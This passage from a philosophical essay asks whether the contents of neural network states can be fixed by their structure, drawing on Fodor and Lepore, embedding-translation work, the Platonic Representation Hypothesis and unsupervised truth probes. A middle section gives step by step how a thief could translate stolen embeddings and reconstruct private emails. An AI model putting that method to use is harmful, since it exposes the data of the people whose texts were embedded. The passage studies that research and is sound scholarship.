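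Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the view in a 1992 book and returned to it several times. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore 1999) argues that we can judge similarity by distance in a space only once we have chosen the space's dimensions, and asks what makes one choice right. Two faces may be close together in a space that includes the width of the nose, but far apart if we replace that dimension with the weight of the face's owner.

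Fodor and Lepore also ask where the dimensions of the space get their meaning. If the concept of a dog gets its content from its position on dimensions such as size and hairiness, those dimensions can't get their content from their relation to the concept of a dog, or the explanation is circular. Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to say that the dimensions get their meaning from causal relations to the world. But if causal relations to red things can give the redness dimension its meaning, why can't causal relations to dogs give the concept of a dog its meaning? If they can, positions in the space have nothing left to explain.

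Their third objection is about comparing different people's concepts. Suppose you know that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara that mine lacks. Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity between positions in spaces with different dimensions is undefined, so the theory provides no measure of how similar our concepts of Nebraska are. Since no two people share all their beliefs, this would be a problem for almost any two people.

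Finally, they doubt that similarity of content would be much use even if we could define it. Being comatose on your deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true of a comatose Nixon. Churchland can answer that my state and yours can have positions that are only similar, while each has an exact position in its own space, and perhaps exact conditions for being true.

### Comparing distances

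Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tried to answer the objection about different dimensions with an experiment. They compared networks only by the distances between each network's states, ignoring the number of dimensions. Suppose that in a network with three hidden units, the distances between the states for a red, a yellow and a green sample are 1, 2 and 3, taking the pairs in a fixed order. In a network with ten hidden units, the distances for the same pairs are 10, 20 and 30. The two lists have a correlation of 1, the highest possible, although the spaces differ in dimension and scale. Rotating or reflecting either space would not change the correlation.

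They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of light at 61 wavelengths, of which the first experiment used 12. Laakso and Cottrell gave these data to different networks in four encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The real encoding had 12 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each wavelength.
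- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 numbers as eight 0s and 1s, which made 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian encoding spread each number over five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The sequential encoding ignored the light and gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit. The list was in order of colour, starting with 115 reds, so the place still carried some information.

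For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They then measured the distance between each pair of the 627 hidden states in each network and correlated the resulting lists of 196,251 distances across networks. In a second experiment, they used the real encoding with all 61 wavelengths and a version of the sequential encoding, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

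| Experiment | What they compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| First | Networks with the same encoding | above 0.87 |
| First | Networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings | above 0.8 |
| First | Networks with sequential and other encodings | somewhat lower |
| Second | Networks with the same encoding and 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Second | Hidden states and the network's own inputs | 0.23 (real), 0.33 (sequential) |
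| Second | Networks with real and sequential encodings | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons can represent the world in similar ways. They also concluded that they had found the criterion of similar content that Fodor and Lepore demanded.

The results for different numbers of hidden units are impressive, because networks of very different sizes arranged their hidden states in nearly the same way, even though those states were not copies of the inputs. The results for different senses are weaker. Before any training, the distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of almost 1, and those in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential encoding was substantially different, and its agreement with the others fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment.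 Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained those networks less. They may be right, but the result still means that networks can learn the same task without arranging their states in the same way.

Fodor and Lepore replied that the experiment does not address their question. They had asked about a space whose dimensions are properties such as hairiness, but the dimensions of an activation space are neurons. Engineers can explain how a jet and a diesel are both engines, and perhaps Laakso and Cottrell can explain how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states. But neither explanation involves meaning, and we would need a further argument that similar states have similar contents.

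This reply fails in part, because similarity between spaces with different dimensions is not undefined. Fodor and Lepore imagine that you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but that you also think they are more animate than turtles. They say that our concepts of a rock might then be quite different, even though my space fits inside yours. But your opinion would presumably move your rock state relative to your turtle state, which would lower the correlation between the distances in your space and those in mine. Laakso and Cottrell still need an argument that this similarity is similarity of content, because they assumed state-space semantics when they chose what to measure.

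The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a different problem in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003). Collateral information is whatever else a thinker happens to know because of her particular history, such as where Guadalajara is. Calvo Garzón argues that a follower of Churchland can't use these simulations to meet the challenge posed by differences in collateral information. One reason to agree is that all the networks learned the same five categories from the same set of samples. They differed in their senses and their size, but not in the way that a thinker who has heard of Guadalajara differs from one who hasn't.

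The method also relies on information from outside the networks. To compare distances, Laakso and Cottrell had to know which state in one network went with which state in another, and they paired states produced by the same colour sample. The pairing depends on the states' causal relation to the samples, which the activations alone wouldn't reveal.

Neuroscientists use a similar method to compare brains with computer models. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed it because individual units in a model are difficult to match to individual recordings from a brain. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. There are now many competing measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that researchers still don't know what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

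### Four states on a square

We can test the view without settling on a measure. Suppose the content of a network's states consists only in the relations among them. Then if we can swap the contents of two states without changing any of those relations, nothing makes one assignment of contents right and the other wrong.

Rapaport cites an example from Rudolf Carnap, who showed how to identify the stations on a railway map with the names removed. You describe each station by its connections to the others. If five lines meet at only one station, that description identifies it. But if the map shows a single circular line with evenly spaced stops, every stop has the same description.

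Take a network with four states, for north, east, south and west, at the corners of a square. If each corner is 1 from the centre, opposite corners are 2 apart and neighbouring corners are about 1.4 apart. There are 24 ways to assign the four directions to the four corners. To count those that leave all the distances as they were, we can place the directions one at a time:

1. North can go at any of the four corners.
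2. South has to go at the corner opposite north.
3. East can go at either of the two remaining corners, and west takes the last one.

This gives 4 × 2 = 8 assignments. We can tell from the distances that two states are opposites, but not whether they are north and south or east and west, or which is which.

A defender of form might look at transitions as well as distances. Perhaps one input, X, moves the network from north to east to south to west, and another input, Y, moves it in the opposite direction. If X means a right turn, we can no longer exchange east and west, and only four assignments remain. But we don't know from the form alone that X means a right turn. If we exchange east and west and also take X to mean a left turn, the distances and transitions still fit, so there are still eight possible assignments.

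The ambiguity disappears if the structure is irregular. Suppose the four states stand for four villages around a harbour, and the distances between the states match those between the villages.

| Distance from the harbour | N–S | E–W | N–E | N–W | S–E | S–W | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 1 km | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Northern village at 2 km | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
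| Northern at 2 km, eastern at 3 km | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1 |

In the second row, we can still swap the eastern and western villages. In the third, all six distances are different, so only one assignment fits. A large network's states are probably too irregular to have many exact symmetries, which favors the view that form can fix meaning.

The symmetry problem extends beyond toy examples. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. But the threshold unit computes OR if we exchange true and false, and logic in general has the same symmetry. Every truth table stays correct if we exchange "and" with "or" and "true" with "false" throughout, and leave "not" alone. To tell which symbol means "and", we have to look at something else, such as which sentences the system would assert.

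### Which four things?

Even in the third row, we assumed that the states stand for villages. Four trees in a park might be arranged in the same proportions, and the states would match them just as well. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like.

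For example, we can assign each of four spoons to a different village and define the "spoon distance" between two spoons as the distance between their villages. This relation is well defined, and it gives the spoons the same structure as the network's states. So if we say only that the states share a structure with some set of things, we have said little more than that the set has at least four members.

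Søgaard thinks the objection doesn't apply to language models. Researchers measure the relation between a model's states by the angle between activation patterns, so that relation is fixed and not every match counts. He also requires the relations in a model of the world to be interpretable, for example by corresponding to distance in time or to one thing being a kind of another. But fixing the measure on the model's side still leaves us free to choose the relation on the world's side, as we did with the spoons. Requiring interpretable relations does rule out spoon distance, but only because we already know which relations in the world matter.

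Someone who thinks syntax can fix meaning could accept this restriction and point to the size of real networks. Four trees might easily match four villages by chance, but some unrelated part of the world would be extremely unlikely to match tens of thousands of a model's states under natural relations such as distance or time.

This is a good answer to coincidences, but many matches are not coincidences. A map of the villages has the same structure as the villages because someone copied it from them. The statistics of English share some of the structure of the world because people use English to describe the world. A model trained on English will therefore match both the language and the world, and making it larger won't help us determine whether its states represent the villages or the words people use about them. Søgaard cites successful matches between the states of one model and those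 of another, or representations of images. But he calls the result only weak reference, because it relates the model to other representations and not directly to the world.

### Matches that matter for success

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) agrees that matching structures are too common to determine content on their own. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids. On his view, a match can determine content only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions.

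First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their colours might match something outside the head, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the match is. A rat has cells that are each active in a particular place, and the strength of the connections between them matches how close the places are. If the rat uses these connections to plan a route to food, a bad match will lead it to the wrong place. Its success is therefore explained by the match with its surroundings, and not by any match the connections might also have with asteroids.

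Williams finds some evidence that language models satisfy the first condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied models that had to name the capital of Poland after an example about France and Paris. In some layers, the models added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when a model was about to answer "China" moved the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but in the others the model's processing seems to respond to a relation between its states.

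The second condition is harder, because it depends on what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that most people haven't heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people will write. He thinks a model's training determines which task it has, an idea he takes from teleosemantic theories of content. A model trained only to predict text has the second task, but one that people have also rewarded for true and helpful answers can have the first.

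He suggests an experiment to test which match a model uses. In a text, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so the structure of the words differs a little from the structure of the facts. Researchers could adjust a model's states to fit one structure more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment makes the model more successful. A model trained only on prediction might still represent the facts if it uses them to predict what people will write.

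Yida Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They moved two models' internal states for cities away from the cities' real coordinates, and the models became worse at identifying a city's country. But they didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing the states' match with word statistics. Williams also objects that they counted true answers as successes, although both models had learned only to predict text.

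Only the first of Williams's two conditions concerns form. We can tell from the weights whether later layers respond to the distance between two states. To tell whether success depends on a match with the villages, we need to know what the network is for and where it is. Suppose the makers of the network with four states trained it to steer a boat to whichever village a passenger asks for. If it goes into the state for the northern village and the boat reaches the eastern one, it has failed. This settles which state stands for which village, even if all four villages are 1 km from the harbour, and it rules out the trees and the spoons. But we could train an identical network to steer a boat around another harbour, and its states would stand for the villages there.

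One of Søgaard's arguments makes this kind of dependence on training look odd. He imagines that a company takes a language model trained only to predict text and trains it further on human feedback, but the model is already so good that none of its weights change. If feedback gives a chatbot's words their reference, the chatbot refers to things and the original model doesn't, although the two are identical. If people then copy both models many times, some of the copies refer and others don't. Søgaard finds this absurd. He is arguing against people who think chatbots can refer but models that only predict text can't, but Williams's account seems to have a similar consequence, since the two models would have different tasks.

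The hallway and clinic examples show that identical devices can have different contents, so the conclusion can't be absurd just because the models are identical. But the two threshold units are connected to different things now, while the two language models differ only in their past and could be answering the same questions from the same people.

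## What does matching one network's states to another's show?

If four states lie at the corners of a square, there are eight ways to assign the compass directions to them that preserve all the distances. If we know which state stands for north, two assignments are left, because east and west can still change places. If we also know which state stands for east, only one assignment is left. Knowing what a few states mean, together with the relations among the states, can therefore settle what the rest mean. If the arrangement is irregular enough, relations alone can pair the states of one system with those of another. Researchers have now done this with real networks.

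### Rotated worlds

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, an early study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether language models given the meanings of a few words could work out the meanings of others. The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, had been trained only on text. The prompts represented directions in text as a grid of digits with one cell marked, and colours as a code giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt labelled some examples with words, such as "left", and the model had to label new ones. Some of these needed a word that the prompt had not explained, such as "right".

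A model might simply remember which code goes with "red", since many web pages list such codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore compared three kinds of world:

- In the normal world, the words have their usual meanings.
- In a rotated world, all the meanings turn together, so "north" might refer to what we call east. The usual pairings are wrong, but "north" is still opposite "south".
- In a scrambled world, the words refer to directions or colours at random, so the relations are lost as well.

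A model that has only memorized pairings should fail in both the rotated and scrambled worlds, while a model that uses relations should fail only in the scrambled one. The smaller models generally did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 did better in the normal and rotated worlds than in the scrambled one.

This suggests that the model had learned some of the structure of directions and colours from text. But that structure fits the normal world and the rotated one equally well, so the model needed the examples in the prompt to distinguish between them. The worlds were also presented as text, so the model matched colour words only with descriptions of colours, not with the colours themselves.

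Later experiments used the internal states of image models instead of written worlds. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 study in which Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a learned linear map. Since 2025, researchers have tried to match states without any known pairs.

### Translating between text models

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, often 768 of them, so that similar passages get similar lists. Two models usually give the same passage completely different lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates one model's lists into another's.

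Suppose a thief copies a company's database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. She knows that the texts are in English, and she has an embedding model of her own that she can run on any text. She can train a translator as follows:

1. She collects embeddings from the unknown model and uses her own model to embed other English texts. No text has to occur in both collections.
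2. She sets up one small network for each model that converts its embeddings into points in a shared space, and another that converts such points back. To translate an embedding, she takes it into the shared space and out on the other side.
3. She trains further networks, called discriminators, to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and adjusts the translator until they can't. The translated embeddings are then spread out in the same way as genuine ones.
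4. A translator could still produce realistic embeddings of the wrong texts. She therefore penalises it if an embedding changes on a trip to the other model's space and back, or to the shared space and back.
5. She also penalises it if translation changes how similar two embeddings are to each other.

Jha and colleagues trained most of their translators on a million passages for each model, from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they checked whether a translated embedding was closer to the correct one than to any other among 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets). Three of their models were built on the same base network, BERT. Their embeddings of ordinary passages matched one another 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation, so the first three rows below cover only pairs of models with different base networks.

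| Test | Correct embedding ranked first |
|---|---|
| New passages from the same collection | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translating into CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions | 0–35% |
| Translating out of CLIP | 0–72% |

The results in the first row are remarkable because guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. The translator also depends on the relations among embeddings. When Jha and colleagues removed the penalty in step 5, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero, though it also fell to zero when they removed the round-trip penalty.

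The method has trouble with small databases as well as unfamiliar kinds of text. For the same pair of models, accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model and 81 per cent with 50,000. Training is also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained a translator between unrelated models fifteen times from different starting weights, only three runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed. They reported the best of several runs for each pair of models, but a thief would have to recognise the best run without knowing the right answers.

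*mini-vec2vec* (Dar 2025) uses a simpler method. It sorts each model's embeddings into clusters and pairs clusters across the models by their similarities to the other clusters in their own model, much as Carnap identified unnamed stations by their connections. It then describes each text by its similarity to every cluster in its own space, and matches it with the texts in the other space that have the most similar descriptions. It uses these rough matches to calculate a linear map from one space to the other, then improves the map by matching again and recalculating.

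According to Dar, this method is at least as accurate as vec2vec, needs 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, and runs on an ordinary processor. The map is close to a rotation. If a near-rotation is enough to translate between the two models, they arrange texts in nearly the same shape and differ mainly in its orientation.

A thief with a good translator can find out what many of the texts behind stolen embeddings are about. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of emails from the energy company Enron and fed the results to an existing program that reconstructs text from embeddings. Another language model judged that, for some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails. But the thief already knows which texts go with which embeddings in her own model, and she can read English. The translator lets her apply that knowledge to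 someone else's database.

### Matching pictures to words

Both models in those experiments process text. It is harder to match an image model with a language model, since their inputs have nothing obvious in common. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with ten classes of things, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes:

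1. They averaged the image model's states for many pictures of each class, which gave ten points.
2. They averaged the language model's states for several phrases about each class, which gave ten more.
3. They measured the distances among the ten picture points and, separately, among the ten word points.
4. Out of the 3,628,800 possible pairings, they looked for the one that made the two sets of distances most alike.

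Most of the 32 image models got more classes right than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The best, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, reached 80 per cent on one collection of pictures and 100 per cent on another with the same ten classes. The results could depend heavily on which pictures were used. For one combination of models, accuracy averaged 69.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24.2 across random selections of pictures.

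The search has to find the best pairing, because a pairing can fit the distances quite well and still be mostly wrong. One standard approximation method got only 38 per cent of the classes right on a problem where the best pairing got all ten right. With more classes, the number of pairings soon becomes too large for an exhaustive search.

For these larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues picked sets of classes whose pictures and words were especially well aligned, and accuracy was often high for sets of fewer than 40 classes. But measuring that alignment requires knowing which words belong to which pictures. So the results show that some large sets can be matched, but not that someone without the answers could find those sets.

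Even with ten classes, people had sorted the pictures by class in advance. When Schnaus and colleagues instead used a program to sort the pictures into clusters and then matched the clusters with words, the best combination of models labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly. That is still about five times better than guessing, but the researchers had chosen ten words they knew would fit.

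The method may not be matching concepts that the image model has learned. In another test, Schnaus and colleagues started with pictures and their correct captions and shuffled more and more of the pairs. The similarity between the two sets of relations fell steadily. But it also fell, from a lower starting point, for image networks with random weights and even for the raw pixels. They attribute this to the fact that pictures of related things often look alike. For example, many animals appear against green landscapes. So some of the similarity between the geometry of pictures and the geometry of words is present before the image network is trained.

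Koepke and colleagues object that results like these come from restricted sets of classes and do not extend to large collections of real data. In such collections, a picture has many suitable captions and vice versa, so there may be no single correct pairing.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation for why an image model and a language model would arrange their states alike, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of the same world. According to the hypothesis, larger and more capable models increasingly recover what lies behind their data, so their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn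 from.

Researchers often test whether two networks' states match with a measure called centred kernel alignment. A kernel is a table of how similar a model's states are for every pair of inputs. Suppose an image model with two units is given pictures of a cat, a dog and a plane, and a language model with one unit is given a caption for each.

| | Image model's state | Language model's state |
|---|---|---|
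| cat | (2, 1) | 2 |
| dog | (1, −1) | 1 |
| plane | (−3, 0) | −3 |

Centring subtracts each unit's average activation over the three inputs. These averages are already zero, so the activations stay the same. To get the similarity of two states, we multiply their matching numbers and add the results. For the cat and the dog, this gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 in the image model and 2 × 1 = 2 in the language model.

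| Pair | Image model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| dog, dog | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| plane, plane | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cat, plane | −6 | −6 | 36 |
| dog, plane | −3 | −3 | 9 |

The last three pairs count twice, because a full table contains both "cat, dog" and "dog, cat". The products add up to 103 + 2 × 47 = 197. We divide this by √(202 × 196), or about 199, where 202 and 196 are the sums of the squared entries in the two full tables. The alignment is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

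Swapping the dog's and the plane's captions would lower the alignment to 0.15. The correct pairing scores highest of all six pairings, so we could have found it without knowing which caption went with which picture. Schnaus and colleagues' search works on the same principle, although their main experiments used differences in distance instead of this measure.

A second measure uses only neighbours. For each picture, we find the ten pictures with the closest states, do the same for its caption among the captions, and calculate what share of the two sets of ten matches. Koepke and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with kernel alignment and relied on neighbours for their main evidence.

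### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike.

Width can raise the measured alignment between two models. If a model has many more units than there are inputs, even random patterns of activation are nearly at right angles to one another. A table comparing the model's activations for every pair of inputs then has large numbers where an input is paired with itself and numbers near zero everywhere else. Two unrelated models will both have tables like this, so their alignment will be high. In the data that Gröger and colleagues examined, the number of units ranged from about one-fifth to eight times the number of inputs.

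The models' depth can also inflate the similarity score. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers give them 288 chances to get a high score by luck, and two with 24 and 40 layers give them 960.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, and recalculated the best score over all the layers. They did this many times, and the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded became the new zero. For instance, if the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. A real score below the threshold counts as 0, and a perfect score is still 1.

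Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Kernel alignment had risen with the language model's ability, but the correction reduced the correlation between them from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, but a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

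The models still shared neighbours, with a correlation of about 0.85 before and after, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which things are near each other. They found the same pattern between language models and models trained on video.

This remaining agreement is also fairly coarse. For one pair of models and the same 1,024 pictures, Koepke and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten. When they looked for neighbours among 15 million pictures, it fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may just be the few other cars, but in a large one, the image model finds cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. When they let the number of neighbours grow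 with the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also conclude that the advantage of stronger language models levels off in recent ones.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of both results. They argue that the trend in overall geometry can vanish because of how the correction treats the best score over many layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or end of the model, the trend kept its direction. They also attribute at least part of the fall in shared neighbours to the use of a larger collection, in which ten neighbours cover a smaller distance. This is compatible with what Koepke and colleagues say about coarse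 agreement. It is therefore still open whether models converge in their overall geometry.

### Where the first interpretation comes from

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if the strongest version of the hypothesis is true, and all large models arrange their states in exactly the same way, we couldn't conclude that the models represent the structure of reality. Alignment compares the relations among one model's states with those among another's. It doesn't explain why a state represents one thing and not another, or when a state is mistaken, which is Fodor's disjunction problem. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To say what the structures represent, we would have to find the states that carry content and work out how the model uses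 them to succeed at a task.

The threshold units in the hallway and the clinic support their argument, because the units' states align perfectly but are about different things. Two models that make the same mistakes could also be perfectly aligned. If both grouped a poisonous mushroom with the edible ones, comparing them would not reveal the error.

Landau and Keren also take Gröger and colleagues' reanalysis as a practical example of the problem, because it found that some of the alignment was accidental. But accidental alignment is a different problem. The correction tests whether two models are more alike than chance would make them. Even if it removed every accidental similarity, we would not know what the remaining ones were about.

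Someone who thinks that form fixes content could answer that the alignment needs an explanation. If one model learns only from pictures and another only from text, and both put cats near dogs, the best explanation is surely that cats and dogs really are alike in some way that affects both pictures and text. This is reasonable for broad categories. But it explains the alignment by what caused the training data, and we can't find those causes in either model's weights. We also need to know something about the data to identify the right cause, which might be the green landscapes.

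The matching experiments do provide good evidence for claim (c), that an informed investigator can recover content from form. The thief starts with a model whose inputs she can read, and Schnaus and colleagues start with words they understand. In both cases, the investigators use geometry to extend a known interpretation to states that nobody had interpreted. They also supply the assumption that the two sets of states are about the same things. If Schnaus and colleagues had tried to match the names of ten musical instruments to the pictures of cats and planes, the search would still have returned a best pairing. This is a practical form of Newman's objection that almost anything can share a structure with almost anything else.

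If we didn't know what either system's states were about, matching them would be like compiling a dictionary between two languages we can't read. We might match every word correctly, and even predict the match for a new word, without knowing what any of them meant.

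## Can meaning be read off without labels?

The thief with the stolen embeddings could interpret them because she had a second model whose texts she could read. Researchers have also looked for content in a single network without using labels. One approach is to search for a state that has the logical properties of truth. Another is to analyze the weights without running the network on any input.

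### A search for truth

A language model may write something false even though its activations carry the right answer. For example, it may have learned to imitate people who share a misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the right answer inside the model without giving their method any right answers. They relied on the fact that truth obeys certain rules, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

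1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for the "No" activations. This removes the obvious difference between the two groups, which is their last word.
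4. Train a probe that turns the activations for a text into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, where p⁺ is its number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. With only this term, the probe could give 0.5 to everything. The second term rewards confidence because it is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is 0, but with only the second term, the probe could give 0 to everything.

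| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairly sure of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Certain of "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe takes the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The answer is "yes" if this is above 0.5.

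Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten collections of questions, using six language models that are now very old. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the collections. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7 per cent.

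The method also seemed to find something that wasn't specific to one task. A probe trained only on product reviews did as well across the collections as probes trained on each of them. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's didn't. This suggested that the model still represented the right answers internally when it gave wrong ones. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from the wrong answers in it.

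The loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. If a probe is certain about every question and has zero loss, a probe that gives all the opposite answers also has zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored both probes and reported the better one, which they could do only because they had the right answers.

They suggest that sentences joined by "and" could in principle show which of the probe's two groups, A and B, contains the true sentences. Joining a sentence from A to one from B with "and" produces a false sentence, so the group the probe puts it in must be the false one. But this works only because we know that "and" means "and". If it meant "or", the same group would be the true one. As we saw with the truth tables, logic looks the same if we swap "and" with "or" and "true" with "false".

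### Any yes/no property will do

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss has no special connection with truth. The proof uses a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if a question has a chosen property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything that a question either has or lacks.

- The first term of the loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0.
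- One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.
- The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

The loss can't be lower than 0, because both terms are squares, so no probe can have a lower loss than this one. The probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that have the property, which might be, for example, mentioning an animal.

| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
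|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are cats fish? | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is Oslo in Spain? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

These four questions can be answered in 16 ways, and for each of them there is a probe with zero loss. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 questions, which can be answered in 2^600 ways, a number with 181 digits.

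Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a second theorem. For any probe, we can pick the questions whose answers we want to change and subtract both numbers from 1, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. The loss stays the same, provided we correct a small bias towards low numbers in its second term. We can therefore turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives whatever answers we like.

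These theorems don't show that training would produce such a probe. The probes in these experiments can only use a direction in activation space, and a direction that only tracks whether a question mentions an animal would not be enough, because it would be equally active for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the question, making p⁺ and p⁻ equal. The network would need a state that combines the property with the answer, one that is high for "animal, Yes" and "no animal, No" but low for the other two combinations. Someone could reasonably hope that few properties other than truth have such a state in practice.

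### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this hope by adding distractions to the texts. They compared contrast-consistent search with two simpler methods that don't use its loss. One finds the direction in which the pairs of activations differ most, and the other sorts the activations into two clusters.

In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. "Banana" was added to the end of half the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On a model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive or negative. The two simpler methods were good at detecting which word had been added. So were many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, and some were perfect. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting values.

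Next, they inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again choosing her opinion at random. The probes now tracked Alice's opinion, although a probe trained on the right answers could still find information about the review in the activations. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. The results would be the same if it had found a representation of Alice's belief.

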